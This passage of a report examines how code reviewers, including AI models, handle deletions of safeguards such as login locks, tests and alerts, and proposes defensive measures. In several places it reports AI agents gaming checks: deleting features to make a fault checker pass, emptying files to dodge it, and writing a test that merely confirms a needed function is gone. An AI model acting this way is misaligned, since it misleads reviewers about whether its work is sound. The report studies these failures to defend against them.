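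The researchers made these patches by deleting a branch before the AI reviewers saw the code, so the deletion didn't appear in the diff. The experiment therefore shows how models handle a new login method without a lock, and gives little evidence about how they handle a diff that marks the lock's own lines with minus signs. The note may be a closer match for such a diff, because minus signs also show the model what was removed. But they don't show that the removed lines were necessary, as the note did.

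Outside the experiment, only someone who already knows what is missing can write such a note. Guo and colleagues tried giving the reviewers an automatically organised summary of the requirements, the changed code and possible gaps. The table shows how GPT-4.1 did with different evidence.

| What GPT-4.1 received | Faulty patches it rejected | Good patches it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The patch alone | 27% | About 0% |
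| An organised summary with possible gaps | 91% | 86% |
| The results of the official tests | 100% | 0% |

The first two rows come from a set of 32 patches and the last from 122 others. The model approved almost every patch when it saw only the patch, and rejected almost every one when given a list of possible gaps. It could separate good patches from bad ones only when it had the test results, and reviewers don't normally have a complete set of tests for a new change. With automatically generated tests and error checks instead, the reviewing system caught 76% of the faulty patches but also rejected 66% of the good ones.

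For a removed safeguard, even real test results may not help, since the developer may have deleted the one test that would fail.

As with the clinical notes, a model can find more missing checks in existing code when it is asked a series of specific questions instead of one general one. *ABSENTIA* (2026) describes a tool that looks for places where a web application fails to check whether a user is allowed to do something. The researchers tried it on 30 known vulnerabilities. An AI agent that searched each application freely found 3 of them, and two conventional analysis programs found none. The agent's model found 19 when the tool had it examine each route (each kind of request that the application accepts) separately. Most of the remaining failures happened after the tool had reached the right route, when the model had to reason about whether a check was necessary.

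### Reviews of changes that introduced real flaws

The October 2026 benchmark by Yang and colleagues, introduced in the first section, comes closer than synthetic omissions to showing how models perform on ordinary changes to large programs, because developers had merged its 265 changes into real projects before anyone reported the flaws. Each model received the diff, the developer's description and the rest of the code, with no hint about the flaw. It got credit only if it explained the flaw's actual cause.

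| Model | Explained the flaw | Reported only other problems | Reported nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 207 | 53 | 5 |
| GPT-6 sol | 202 | 49 | 14 |
| GLM 5.3 | 198 | 66 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 196 | 63 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 157 | 100 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 148 | 76 | 41 |
| GPT-6 luna | 147 | 76 | 42 |
| MiniMax M3 | 86 | 126 | 53 |

The top four models each explained about three-quarters of the flaws, and the differences between them could be due to chance. This is much better than one might expect from the results on omissions. Progress has also been quick. GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol had missed, and missed only 4 that the older model had found.

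Reviewers had to look beyond the changed lines to find many of these flaws, as they usually must with a removal. A change to Wasmtime, a program for running code in isolation, made a function expect a different numbering of data tables. Unchanged code still used the old numbering and could therefore reach the wrong table. A reviewer can't see this from the diff alone, because each piece of code looks reasonable by itself.

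Yang and colleagues don't report separate results for removed or missing checks. They group the flaws by type, and the models explained an average of 73.1% of memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, but only 51.5% of logic errors. Logic errors also made up 13 of the 23 flaws that no model found. Missing safeguards could fall into either group, so neither group can stand in for them. A deleted check on the length of an input would probably count as a memory-safety flaw, while a deleted permission check would more likely count as a logic error.

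The benchmark also leaves out many kinds of removal. The researchers required a concrete security failure that an attacker could plausibly trigger, and they excluded changes that affected only tests. A deleted log or a raised alert threshold would rarely qualify. The results are good evidence that current models can find many real vulnerabilities, including some that depend on distant code, but they don't show how the same models would judge the removal of a monitor.

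Earlier benchmarks that covered all kinds of review comments gave lower scores. In *SWE-PRBench* (2026), eight models found an average of about 26% of the problems that human reviewers had raised in 100 pull requests, and none found more than 31%. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested reviews over several rounds of revision, and the best model's F1 was slightly above 0.55. These scores aren't directly comparable with those of Yang and colleagues, because human comments cover many matters besides security, and a model can fail to repeat one without missing anything dangerous.

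*CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that removed checks were no more common among the planted flaws that AI reviewers missed than among those they caught. However, some reviewers missed more flaws when the change had removed a regression test, which checks that an old bug has not returned.

### Correct code that AI reviewers reject

AI reviewers often reject correct code, so a company can't correct for their mistakes just by telling them to be stricter. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) took more than 700 small programming tasks, each with a correct solution and a buggy one. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether each program met its written requirement, without giving them tests to run.

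The models frequently rejected correct programs, and they did so more often when Jin and Chen asked for an explanation and a corrected version than when they asked only for a yes or no. Perhaps a request for a correction leads a model to look for something to correct. The models also accepted some of the buggy programs, so a high standard alone doesn't explain the rejections.

These were short functions rather than diffs, and some of the models were already old in early 2026. Still, GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern in the study by Guo and colleagues, rejecting 86% of good patches. Rejections from such a reviewer would barely help a team find harmful removals. Suppose developers propose 2,000 deletions, of which 100 are harmful, and the reviewer rejects 91% of the harmful ones and 86% of the others. It would reject 1,725 deletions, and 5.3% of those would be harmful, compared with 5% of all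 the deletions proposed.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deletions | 100 | 1,900 | 5.0% |
| Rejected | 91 | 1,634 | 5.3% |
| Approved | 9 | 266 | 3.3% |

The reviewer caught 91 of the 100 harmful deletions, but a deletion it rejects is barely more likely to be harmful than any other, so the developers would soon learn to ignore its rejections. A study that counted only the harmful removals an AI reviewer blocked would not reveal this problem.

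Security reviews involve a similar trade-off. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 sol inside a tool that OpenAI designed for security reviews, and its detection rate was 8.3 percentage points lower than in ordinary use, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Claude Opus 5.5's detection rate was 7.7 points higher inside a comparable tool from Anthropic, but it also reported more problems for developers to read and cost about ten times as much. The models also reviewed versions of the changes in which the flaw was already fixed, and in about three-quarters of those reviews they still reported a problem in a file that had contained the flaw. Some of these reports may have been about other real bugs, and the researchers didn't measure how many were false alarms.

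Jin and Chen propose checking a model's objection by running tests on both the original program and the model's corrected version. If the original passes, the objection was probably mistaken. This method makes sense for ordinary bugs but could fail for safeguards. If an AI reviewer objects to the shop's change and restores the lock, both versions will pass any tests that never enter a series of wrong passwords. The method would dismiss a correct objection unless the extra tests that Jin and Chen generate from the written requirements covered the lock.

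### How a stated purpose changes the verdict

The description of the shop's change mentions support costs but not password guessing. An AI reviewer usually receives such a description with the diff. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured how much such surrounding text affects a model's verdict. They gave eight models the same pieces of code, some vulnerable and some safe, in three programming languages, and varied only the accompanying words.

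| What varied | Reassuring version | Alarming version | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The purpose of the review | Confirm that the code meets security standards | Look for security threats | 33.2% |
| An earlier result | An analysis found the code safe | An analysis found it vulnerable | 23.5% |
| The author | A senior security engineer | A newly hired junior developer | 18.4% |

The last column gives the researchers' measure of how far verdicts moved between the two versions, averaged over the eight models, all of which were affected to some degree. Most flagged less code after reassuring words and more after alarming ones, but a few did the opposite in response to the author or the earlier result.

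Alarming words made the models flag more vulnerable code and more safe code, by nearly equal amounts, so the models got no better at telling the two apart. Often a model changed its verdict to "vulnerable" but couldn't identify the flaw. As with the clinical notes and the patches, changing the instructions makes a model more or less likely to flag a problem, but it doesn't supply the missing knowledge.

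Some flaws have a recognisable pattern, while others can be found only by reasoning about what the code does. The effect was 1.3 to 2 times as large for the second kind, which probably includes removed safeguards, since a safeguard's importance depends on the rest of the system. However, the models judged isolated pieces of code and had to explain each verdict in at most ten words. A reviewer that can reason at length and search the whole project may rely less on the description.

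Other evidence is mixed. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) also reports that models' verdicts shifted with framing, especially when the prompt presented the code as free of bugs. But *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a study by Thornton in which misleading comments had no significant effect on frontier models across 100 samples. A test of that size could easily miss a moderate effect. Comments in the code may also influence a model less than the review instructions do.

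None of these experiments used the word "cleanup" or compared deletions with additions. They do make it plausible that "remove obsolete lock" would get a milder review than "remove limit on password guessing". This could matter in a system such as Meta's RADAR, where the AI reviewer has to decide whether a deletion only removes dead code. But a label like "cleanup" can also be true and useful. If most changes with that label are harmless, a reviewer, human or AI, should give it some weight but still check what the deleted lines did.

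Researchers could easily run this experiment by giving a model the shop's diff hundreds of times, describing it as "cleanup" in half the cases and "login change" in the rest, and doing the same with harmless deletions. If the "cleanup" label lowered the model's risk ratings equally for harmful and harmless deletions, it would make the model more lenient but no more accurate.

### Models that delete too little

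When models write code themselves, they tend to make the opposite mistake and remove too little. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* compares AI agents' repairs with those of the original developers. Even on tasks that all five agents solved, the best agent made, on average, only 71.7% of the developers' deletions. In 29.0% of the repairs that passed the tests, the agent kept the code that the developer removed and added a condition to bypass it.

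Asked to remove the shop's account lock, such an agent might write this:

```diff
+LOCKING_ENABLED = False
+
 def log_in(username, password):
     account = find_account(username)
-    if account.recent_failures >= MAX_ATTEMPTS:
+    if LOCKING_ENABLED and account.recent_failures >= MAX_ATTEMPTS:
         lock(account)
         return "Account locked. Contact support."
```

The lock never runs, so customers have lost the same protection as if the agent had deleted it. But the new file still contains all the code for locking an account, and a reviewer who skims it could think the lock still works. Reluctance to delete code can therefore make a removal harder to see.

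The researchers also built a set of 200 tasks in which the only correct edit was a deletion. Twelve models succeeded on between 18.0% and 79.0% of the tasks. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol exactly which lines to remove raised its success rate only to 80.5%, because it often also deleted neighbouring code or added something new. So the models had difficulty with the edit itself, beyond any reluctance to make it.

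These results concern what models write, and a model could behave differently as a reviewer. It might object to deletions because it seldom makes them, or it might approve deletions it would never have proposed. The study didn't test how models judge deletions made by others, so it doesn't support either possibility over the other.

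## How to tell harmful removals from routine cleanup

The shop wants to catch the deletion of its account lock without making developers justify every deletion of an unused function. How much scrutiny removals deserve depends on how many are harmful, and there are good reasons to think most aren't.

### The case for a low rating

Most deleted lines disappear as part of a larger removal. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) tracked the lines of 120 TypeScript projects and tried not to count moved or edited lines as deleted. In a sample of about two million lines, 15.3% disappeared along with their whole file, 10.3% in an edit that deleted more than 20 lines of the file, and 8.2% in a smaller edit. About three-quarters of the deleted lines were therefore part of a larger removal. Such removals could still be harmful, but when a developer shuts down the shop's gift-voucher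 page, the forty functions behind it are seldom still needed.

Large companies delete too much code to investigate every deletion at length. Norman (2023) reports that Google's Sensenmann, a program that finds unused code and proposes deleting it, submits over 1,000 changes a week and has deleted nearly 5% of the company's C++ code. He also reports an estimate that automatic deletion has saved tens of times its cost in maintenance. Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023) describes a similar system that deleted more than 100 million lines in five years.

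Leaving unused code in place also carries risks. *JavaScript Dead Code Identification, Elimination, and Empirical Assessment* (2023) summarises experiments in which unused code made programs harder to understand. Old code can also start running again by accident. Many companies use feature flags, settings that turn part of a program on or off without a new release. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) describes a trading firm that reused an old flag during a deployment and set off $460 million in unintended trades within 45 minutes.

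Removing dead code may also make later changes safer. *Code Improvement Practices at Meta* (Mockus, Rigby and colleagues, 2025) compared the three months before a cleanup that touched 316 files with the three months after it. The earlier period had 57% of the ordinary changes to those files but 76% of the changes that caused outages, so a change made after the cleanup was less than half as likely to cause an outage. However, engineers hadn't chosen the files at random, and files that have recently caused unusually many outages tend to cause fewer afterward anyway.

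Tests can also be more trouble than they are worth. *On the Diagnosis of Flaky Job Failures* (2025) found that a quarter of failed CI jobs across 80 projects at TELUS, a Canadian telecoms company, were flaky. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) cites an estimate that flaky tests take up at least 2.5% of developers' productive time, or one hour in a 40-hour week. Flaky tests also make real failures easier to dismiss. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026) cites surveys in which developers ran into flaky and genuine test failures about equally often and lost confidence in CI.

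Repairing a flaky test is an alternative to deleting it. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) found that 75% of the flaky tests it studied failed in clusters that shared a cause. The average cluster had 13.5 tests, so one repair could fix many of them. Repairs can also be automated. In *FlakyGuard* (2025), developers gave a tool's repairs an average of 4.42 out of 5 for quality.

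Noisy alerts raise a similar problem, and some of the clearest measurements come from medicine. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed how 112 clinicians responded to more than a million reminders about recommended care. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats.

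Clinicians' responses to newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time, so the number of alerts and their repetition seem to matter more than growing used to a particular one. This evidence comes from comparing clinicians rather than from an experiment, but cutting the number of alerts has helped in practice. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where staff received 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. Stricter criteria cut the number of alerts by 75%, and staff accepted a larger share of the remaining alerts.

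*AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reports on four systems at a large internet company that together produced about 10.7 million alerts in nine days, against 618 incidents. One incident can set off many alerts, so the extra alerts weren't all false, but with about 17,000 alerts per incident, the engineers had good reason to switch some off.

When an AI tool suggested changes to the alert rules to reduce the noise, those engineers accepted 81% of its proposals to merge duplicates but only 25% of its changes to thresholds and 11% of its time-based conditions, such as silencing a daily spike. This is some evidence against the claim that reviewers underrate the risk of removals, but it is limited because the proposals came from a machine and Yu and colleagues don't report whether the rejected ones would have done harm.

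### Dead code and idle safeguards

Cleanup programs usually look for inactivity, but a safeguard can also be inactive for years. The table's last column gives hypothetical examples from the shop.

| Target | Sign that nobody needs it | Safeguard that could look unused |
|---|---|---|
| Programs at Google | Nobody has run it for a long time | A tool that restores customer data from a backup |
| Feature flags at DoorDash, a food delivery company | Nobody has modified it for 90 days | A switch that stops card payments during a fraud attack |
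| Web addresses at Meta | It receives no requests | A page that staff use only when the main site is down |

Mockus and colleagues note that one risk of removing dead code is that it may turn out to be code engineers use in an emergency. Meta encourages deletion by giving a profile badge to engineers who have deleted 100,000 lines or more. The badge probably leads to a lot of useful cleanup, but it gives engineers no reason to ask what an idle piece of code is for.

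The companies know that automated cleanup can delete the wrong code. Google keeps a list of programs that Sensenmann must leave alone. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) describes a separate effort at Google to clean up flags whose values haven't changed for a long time. DoorDash excludes certain flags from cleanup. Meta's system also searches for any mention of the code's name, in case another program calls it in a way that the main analysis missed. Even so, Meta acknowledges that some wrong deletions have reached users.

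A poor definition of "unused" can cause mistakes even when the deleted code isn't a safeguard. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) examines a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, in which no other file used 454,574 of the definitions and results. Their own files still used 96.5% of them. One change deleted eight such items, and contributors had to undo part of it because six were still in use. People discover this kind of mistake quickly because a proof checker rejects a file that refers to something missing, whereas a missing account lock produces no such error.

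DoorDash's results are encouraging but have the same limitation. AI agents produced usable changes for 45 of 50 old flags, and Chandratre and Datar observed no bugs in any of the 50. With only 50 flags, the true rate of harmful removals could still be as high as 6%. And if one of the flags had been an emergency switch, nobody would have noticed the harm from removing it until the switch was needed.

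### Eighteen true alarms and 98 false ones

Suppose developers propose 1,000 removals, 20 of them harmful, and a check flags 90% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Harmless removals far outnumber harmful ones, so 98 of the check's 116 alarms are false, even though the check sounds accurate. If a reviewer spends half an hour on each alarm, she spends 58 hours to find 18 harmful removals, or a little over three hours each. Examining all 1,000 removals that closely would take 500 hours, or 25 hours for each harmful one. The check is therefore well worth having, as long as she still reads the flagged changes carefully after a long run of false alarms.

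A narrower rule might flag only changes that remove something the team has recorded as a safeguard. Suppose this rule catches 70% of harmful removals and flags 1% of harmless ones.

| What the reviewer examines | Harmful | Harmless | Share that is harmful | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every removal | 20 | 980 | 2% | 500 hours |
| Those the first check flags | 18 | 98 | 16% | 58 hours |
| Those the narrower rule flags | 14 | 10 | 58% | 12 hours |

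The narrower rule misses four more harmful removals than the broader check but saves 46 hours of work. If reviewers always gave alarms their full attention, the broader check would be better whenever preventing a harmful removal is worth more than about 11 hours of work. But reviewers probably become less attentive as false alarms increase. If they properly examine every alarm from the narrower rule but only three-quarters of those from the broader check, they will find about 14 harmful removals either way.

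The shares in this example are invented, and nobody seems to have measured what proportion of removals in real projects are harmful. The problem gets worse as harm becomes rarer. Adams and colleagues give an example in which Meta's risk score flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. If 20 out of 10,000 changes cause incidents, the score would flag 1,000 changes, only 12 of which would cause an incident.

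If a team narrowed its rule to small deletions, Gurov's figures suggest it would skip about three-quarters of all deleted lines. The number of changes to check would fall by less, since one large cleanup can delete thousands of lines. The team would also miss the deletion of a whole security program. A rule based on what the lines do would fit the danger better. For instance, it could flag the deletion of a line that refuses a request, writes to a security log or raises an alert.

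### Marking safeguards before anyone removes them

The cheapest measure is to write down the reason for each safeguard and who is responsible for it. If the shop puts this next to the code, anyone who deletes the lock will normally delete the explanation too, and the reviewer will see both:

```diff
-    # SAFEGUARD: limits password guessing. Owner: security team.
-    # Before removing this, check that something else limits guessing.
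-    if account.recent_failures >= MAX_ATTEMPTS:
-        lock(account)
-        return "Account locked. Contact support."
```

CI can also search deleted lines for the word "SAFEGUARD" and request the owner's approval for the change. This helps a reviewer who misunderstands the lock more than one who underestimates the danger. The search would miss a new value for `MAX_ATTEMPTS` in another file unless that line had its own "SAFEGUARD" comment. Comments also go out of date as owners change jobs.

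Companies that delete code automatically already treat background information and ownership as important. Norman says the description of each deletion must be short but still tell every reviewer enough to judge it. At DoorDash, a daily program opens a ticket for each old flag and assigns it to the person who created the flag. An engineer confirms the flag's correct final value before an AI agent removes anything. Neither company has published a test of whether these practices prevent harmful removals. The explanation may not need to be long, since Braz and colleagues found that a brief instruction to think about security helped reviewers greatly, while checklists had no clear additional benefit.

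A list of safeguards before and after the change would cover settings and monitors as well as code. A program could read both versions and print the comparison at the top of the pull request:

```text
Safeguard                      Before    After
Limit on login attempts        5         none
Log of failed logins           on        on
Alert on failed logins         1,000     1,000
```

The reviewer can then ask about the word "none". Marking gaps in a text similarly helped language models. The list can't show the loss of a safeguard that nobody added to it. A listed value can also stay the same while other code makes it useless, as when the shop resets the failure count for business partners.

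In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) had AI agents repair planted faults in pull requests from ten open-source projects, using a checker that told them where the faults were. The agents sometimes got rid of a fault by deleting the newly added file that contained it, along with the feature the file provided. Three models removed features in 65 of 375 attempts with this checker, and in 9 of 375 when it also reported deleted files.

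Wynter's company sells the checker, although a separate program scored the results. The deleted files held new features, not safeguards, but the experiment shows that a comparison can catch a removal that looks like a successful repair. The check detected only missing files, so an agent could evade it by emptying a file instead of deleting it.

A reviewer may also need to give a separate answer about each missing item. Fox and colleagues had AI checkers look for omissions in clinical notes. Giving the checkers a list of facts accounted for about a third of the improvement, and requiring a separate verdict on each fact accounted for the rest. The shop could therefore require the reviewer to state what replaces the login limit before approving the change.

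### Tests and limits on coverage

A test that fails when the safeguard is gone gives the clearest warning, because CI can block the change even if nobody notices the deletion. The test should submit a fixed number of wrong passwords, such as ten, so that it also catches a raised limit. But the developer can delete or alter the test in the same pull request, so the shop could require the security team to approve any change to the tests on its list.

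Tests are more trustworthy when whoever removed the code didn't write them. *RepoClean* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) put obsolete code back into 34 Python projects and asked seven AI models to clean it up. In one case, Kimi K3 deleted a function that the program still needed, then wrote a test that checked only that the function was gone. That test passed, while an older test that called the function failed.

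The models broke something that had worked before in 115 of 1,400 attempts. In 72 of those, they also repaired at least one failing test file, so a reviewer who looked only at the repairs would have viewed the attempt favourably. Existing tests could reveal these failures, but the same kind of cleanup could remove an untested safeguard without causing any test to fail.

Rules that block drops in test coverage can catch some deleted tests, but they work less well for other removals. Suppose the shop has no test for the lock, so its tests run six of the eight lines in the login function. Deleting the lock leaves five lines, all of which the tests run, so coverage rises from 75% to 100% and the rule would allow the change. The rule could also block useful cleanup, since deleting well-tested but obsolete code can lower a project's average coverage.

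DoorDash requires tests to run at least 95% of the lines that a cleanup changes. This rule caught six changes that needed more tests, but it is little help with a change that only deletes lines, because there are no new lines to run. A minimum mutation score would catch a weakened assertion, but it would miss a change that deletes a safeguard together with its test.

### Checks on the running system

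Some removals never pass through a pull request, and reviewers will miss others. A second monitor can limit the damage by checking that the first still sends a regular signal. If the shop's log of failed logins sends a message every minute, the second monitor can raise an alert when five minutes pass without one, whether the cause is a deleted line, a full disk or an expired certificate like the one at Equifax.

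The regular signal shows only that the first monitor is running. The shop's monitor would still send it on time even if its threshold were too high to set off an alert. Such checks can also add noise, and Yu and colleagues mention them as a source of persistent false alarms.

A team can plant faults to test whether a protection works. Every night, a program could enter ten wrong passwords for a test account on the live website and confirm that the next login fails, even with the correct password. It could also send the monitor a made-up count of 6,000 failed logins and check that an engineer gets the alert. This would test the account lock every day, whereas a real attack might not come for months.

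Chemical plants do something similar with equipment that rarely has to act. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains that the chance of an undetected dangerous failure grows over time. Regular tests limit how long such a failure can last. When failures are rare and staff repair them as soon as a test finds them, the average share of time without protection is roughly:

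**failures per year × years between tests ÷ 2**

If the shop silently loses its account lock once every ten years on average, a yearly test would leave it without a lock about 5% of the time, and a weekly test about 0.1%. These figures hold only if the test detects every loss. But a planted attack covers only the kinds of attack someone thought of, and developers might exempt the test account from the limit without realising what they had disabled.

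Testing against past events can catch some harmful removals before release. The tool that Yu and colleagues describe replays old alerts under each proposed rule and rejects any rule that would have suppressed an important one. The shop could do the same with last spring's attack, though the replay wouldn't test for kinds of attack the shop has never had.

### Exceptions that expire

Developers often disable a safeguard for what they expect to be a few days. An expiry date makes the protection return unless someone decides otherwise. For example, the shop could skip its lock test like this:

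```python
@skip(until="2027-01-15", reason="login bug", owner="Ana")
```

After January 15, CI would run the test again. This addresses a common failure Kim and colleagues found, in which developers fix the original problem but leave the test off. A reminder alone may not be enough. DoorDash opens a ticket for every old flag, yet it had 1,659 old flags in May 2026 and was adding about 2,300 new flags each month.

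Expiry doesn't help when a developer presents a removal as permanent, and people can keep renewing an exception without reviewing it. Restoring a safeguard can also cause trouble, for instance if the login limit returns during a sale and locks out customers. The owner should get a warning a few days before the exception expires, with the option to extend it and give a reason.

### How process plants authorise a bypass

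Process industries, such as chemicals and oil, have long experience with switching off protections. A safety instrumented system combines sensors, a controller and devices such as valves. It can close a tank's inlet when the tank is about to overflow. Engineers sometimes have to disable part of the system to replace a sensor. Instrumentation Tools uses "bypass", "override" and "inhibit" for actions that stop a safety device from performing its intended function.

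UKOPA (2025), a document from the association of British pipeline operators, includes guidance for safety inspectors on permanent reductions in protection, under which "relaxation of control measures will be exceptional". Its examples are new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than previously thought, or a significant fall in the number of people at risk. In both, the danger itself has become smaller. A long period without accidents isn't among the examples, and it would be weak evidence that the danger had fallen, for the same reasons as with the shop's lock.

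A temporary bypass is more routine but still needs permission. Automation Forum's *IEC 61511 Safety Bypass and Override* outlines the procedure under IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems. For the tank, it might work like this:

1. The engineer explains why the work requires a bypass, and the plant assesses the risk of running without the automatic shut-off.
2. The plant arranges a substitute, such as an operator who watches the level and can close the inlet by hand.
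3. The permission sets a time limit, after which the bypass must end or staff must justify it again.
4. When the work is finished, staff return the shut-off to service and confirm that it works.

*Bypassing Safety Controls* (2024), a safety rule from the British hydraulics trade association BFPA, requires workers to get authorisation before disabling any safety-critical control, including alarms and monitoring equipment. By that standard, switching off the shop's alert would need the same permission as removing the lock.

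Much of this applies to software. The shop could require a reason, a substitute, an expiry date and approval from someone who doesn't benefit from the removal. Requiring a substitute is especially useful because the developer must then say what will limit password guessing once the lock is gone. At Bhopal, the same requirement would have forced managers to say what replaced the refrigeration.

Reviewers could also use another test from the inspectors' guidance, which requires companies to weigh any risk a measure moves onto other people against its benefit. In the shop's case, the support staff save several hours a week, but customers would suffer much of the harm from a break-in.

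Other parts of the procedure are harder to apply to software. Plant operators already know which devices belong to the safety system, but a software team would first have to identify its safeguards. A large software company also makes tens of thousands of changes a day, while a plant may handle only a few bypasses at a time, so requiring a permit for every deletion would cause the same fatigue as a noisy alert. And a deleted function stays deleted until someone restores it, unlike a plant bypass, which usually ends when the work is finished.

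Software has some advantages too. Engineers can keep a full record of what they removed and often restore it in minutes. They can attack a copy of the website as many times as they like, which is much safer than overfilling a chemical tank to see if the valve closes.

### The login change with these measures in place

Suppose the shop had adopted all seven measures before its developer proposed deleting the account lock.

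| Measure | Result | Would it raise the rating before the merge? |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded reason and owner | The diff shows the reason, and the security team must approve | Yes |
| List of safeguards | The login limit goes from 5 to "none" | Yes |
| Test with ten wrong passwords | The test fails | Yes, unless the same change removes it |
| Limit on falling coverage | Coverage stays at 100% or rises to it | No |
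| Second monitor | The log of failed logins still sends its signal | No |
| Planted attack | The attacker's last guess succeeds | Only if it runs on a copy of the site first |
| Automatic expiry | The developer intends the change to be permanent | No |

The first three would each have given the reviewer a reason to stop, and they take little effort once the shop has identified the lock as a safeguard. They would have to override the risk score, because such a small change would still pass it.

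Even with a warning, the reviewer would not know whether the deletion is harmful. If the shop also has a gateway that blocks password guessing, a fairly low rating is correct. The planted attack can settle this if it is run before the merge against a copy of the whole site, including the gateway. It should try every login route, because a gateway that protects the website might not protect the mobile app.
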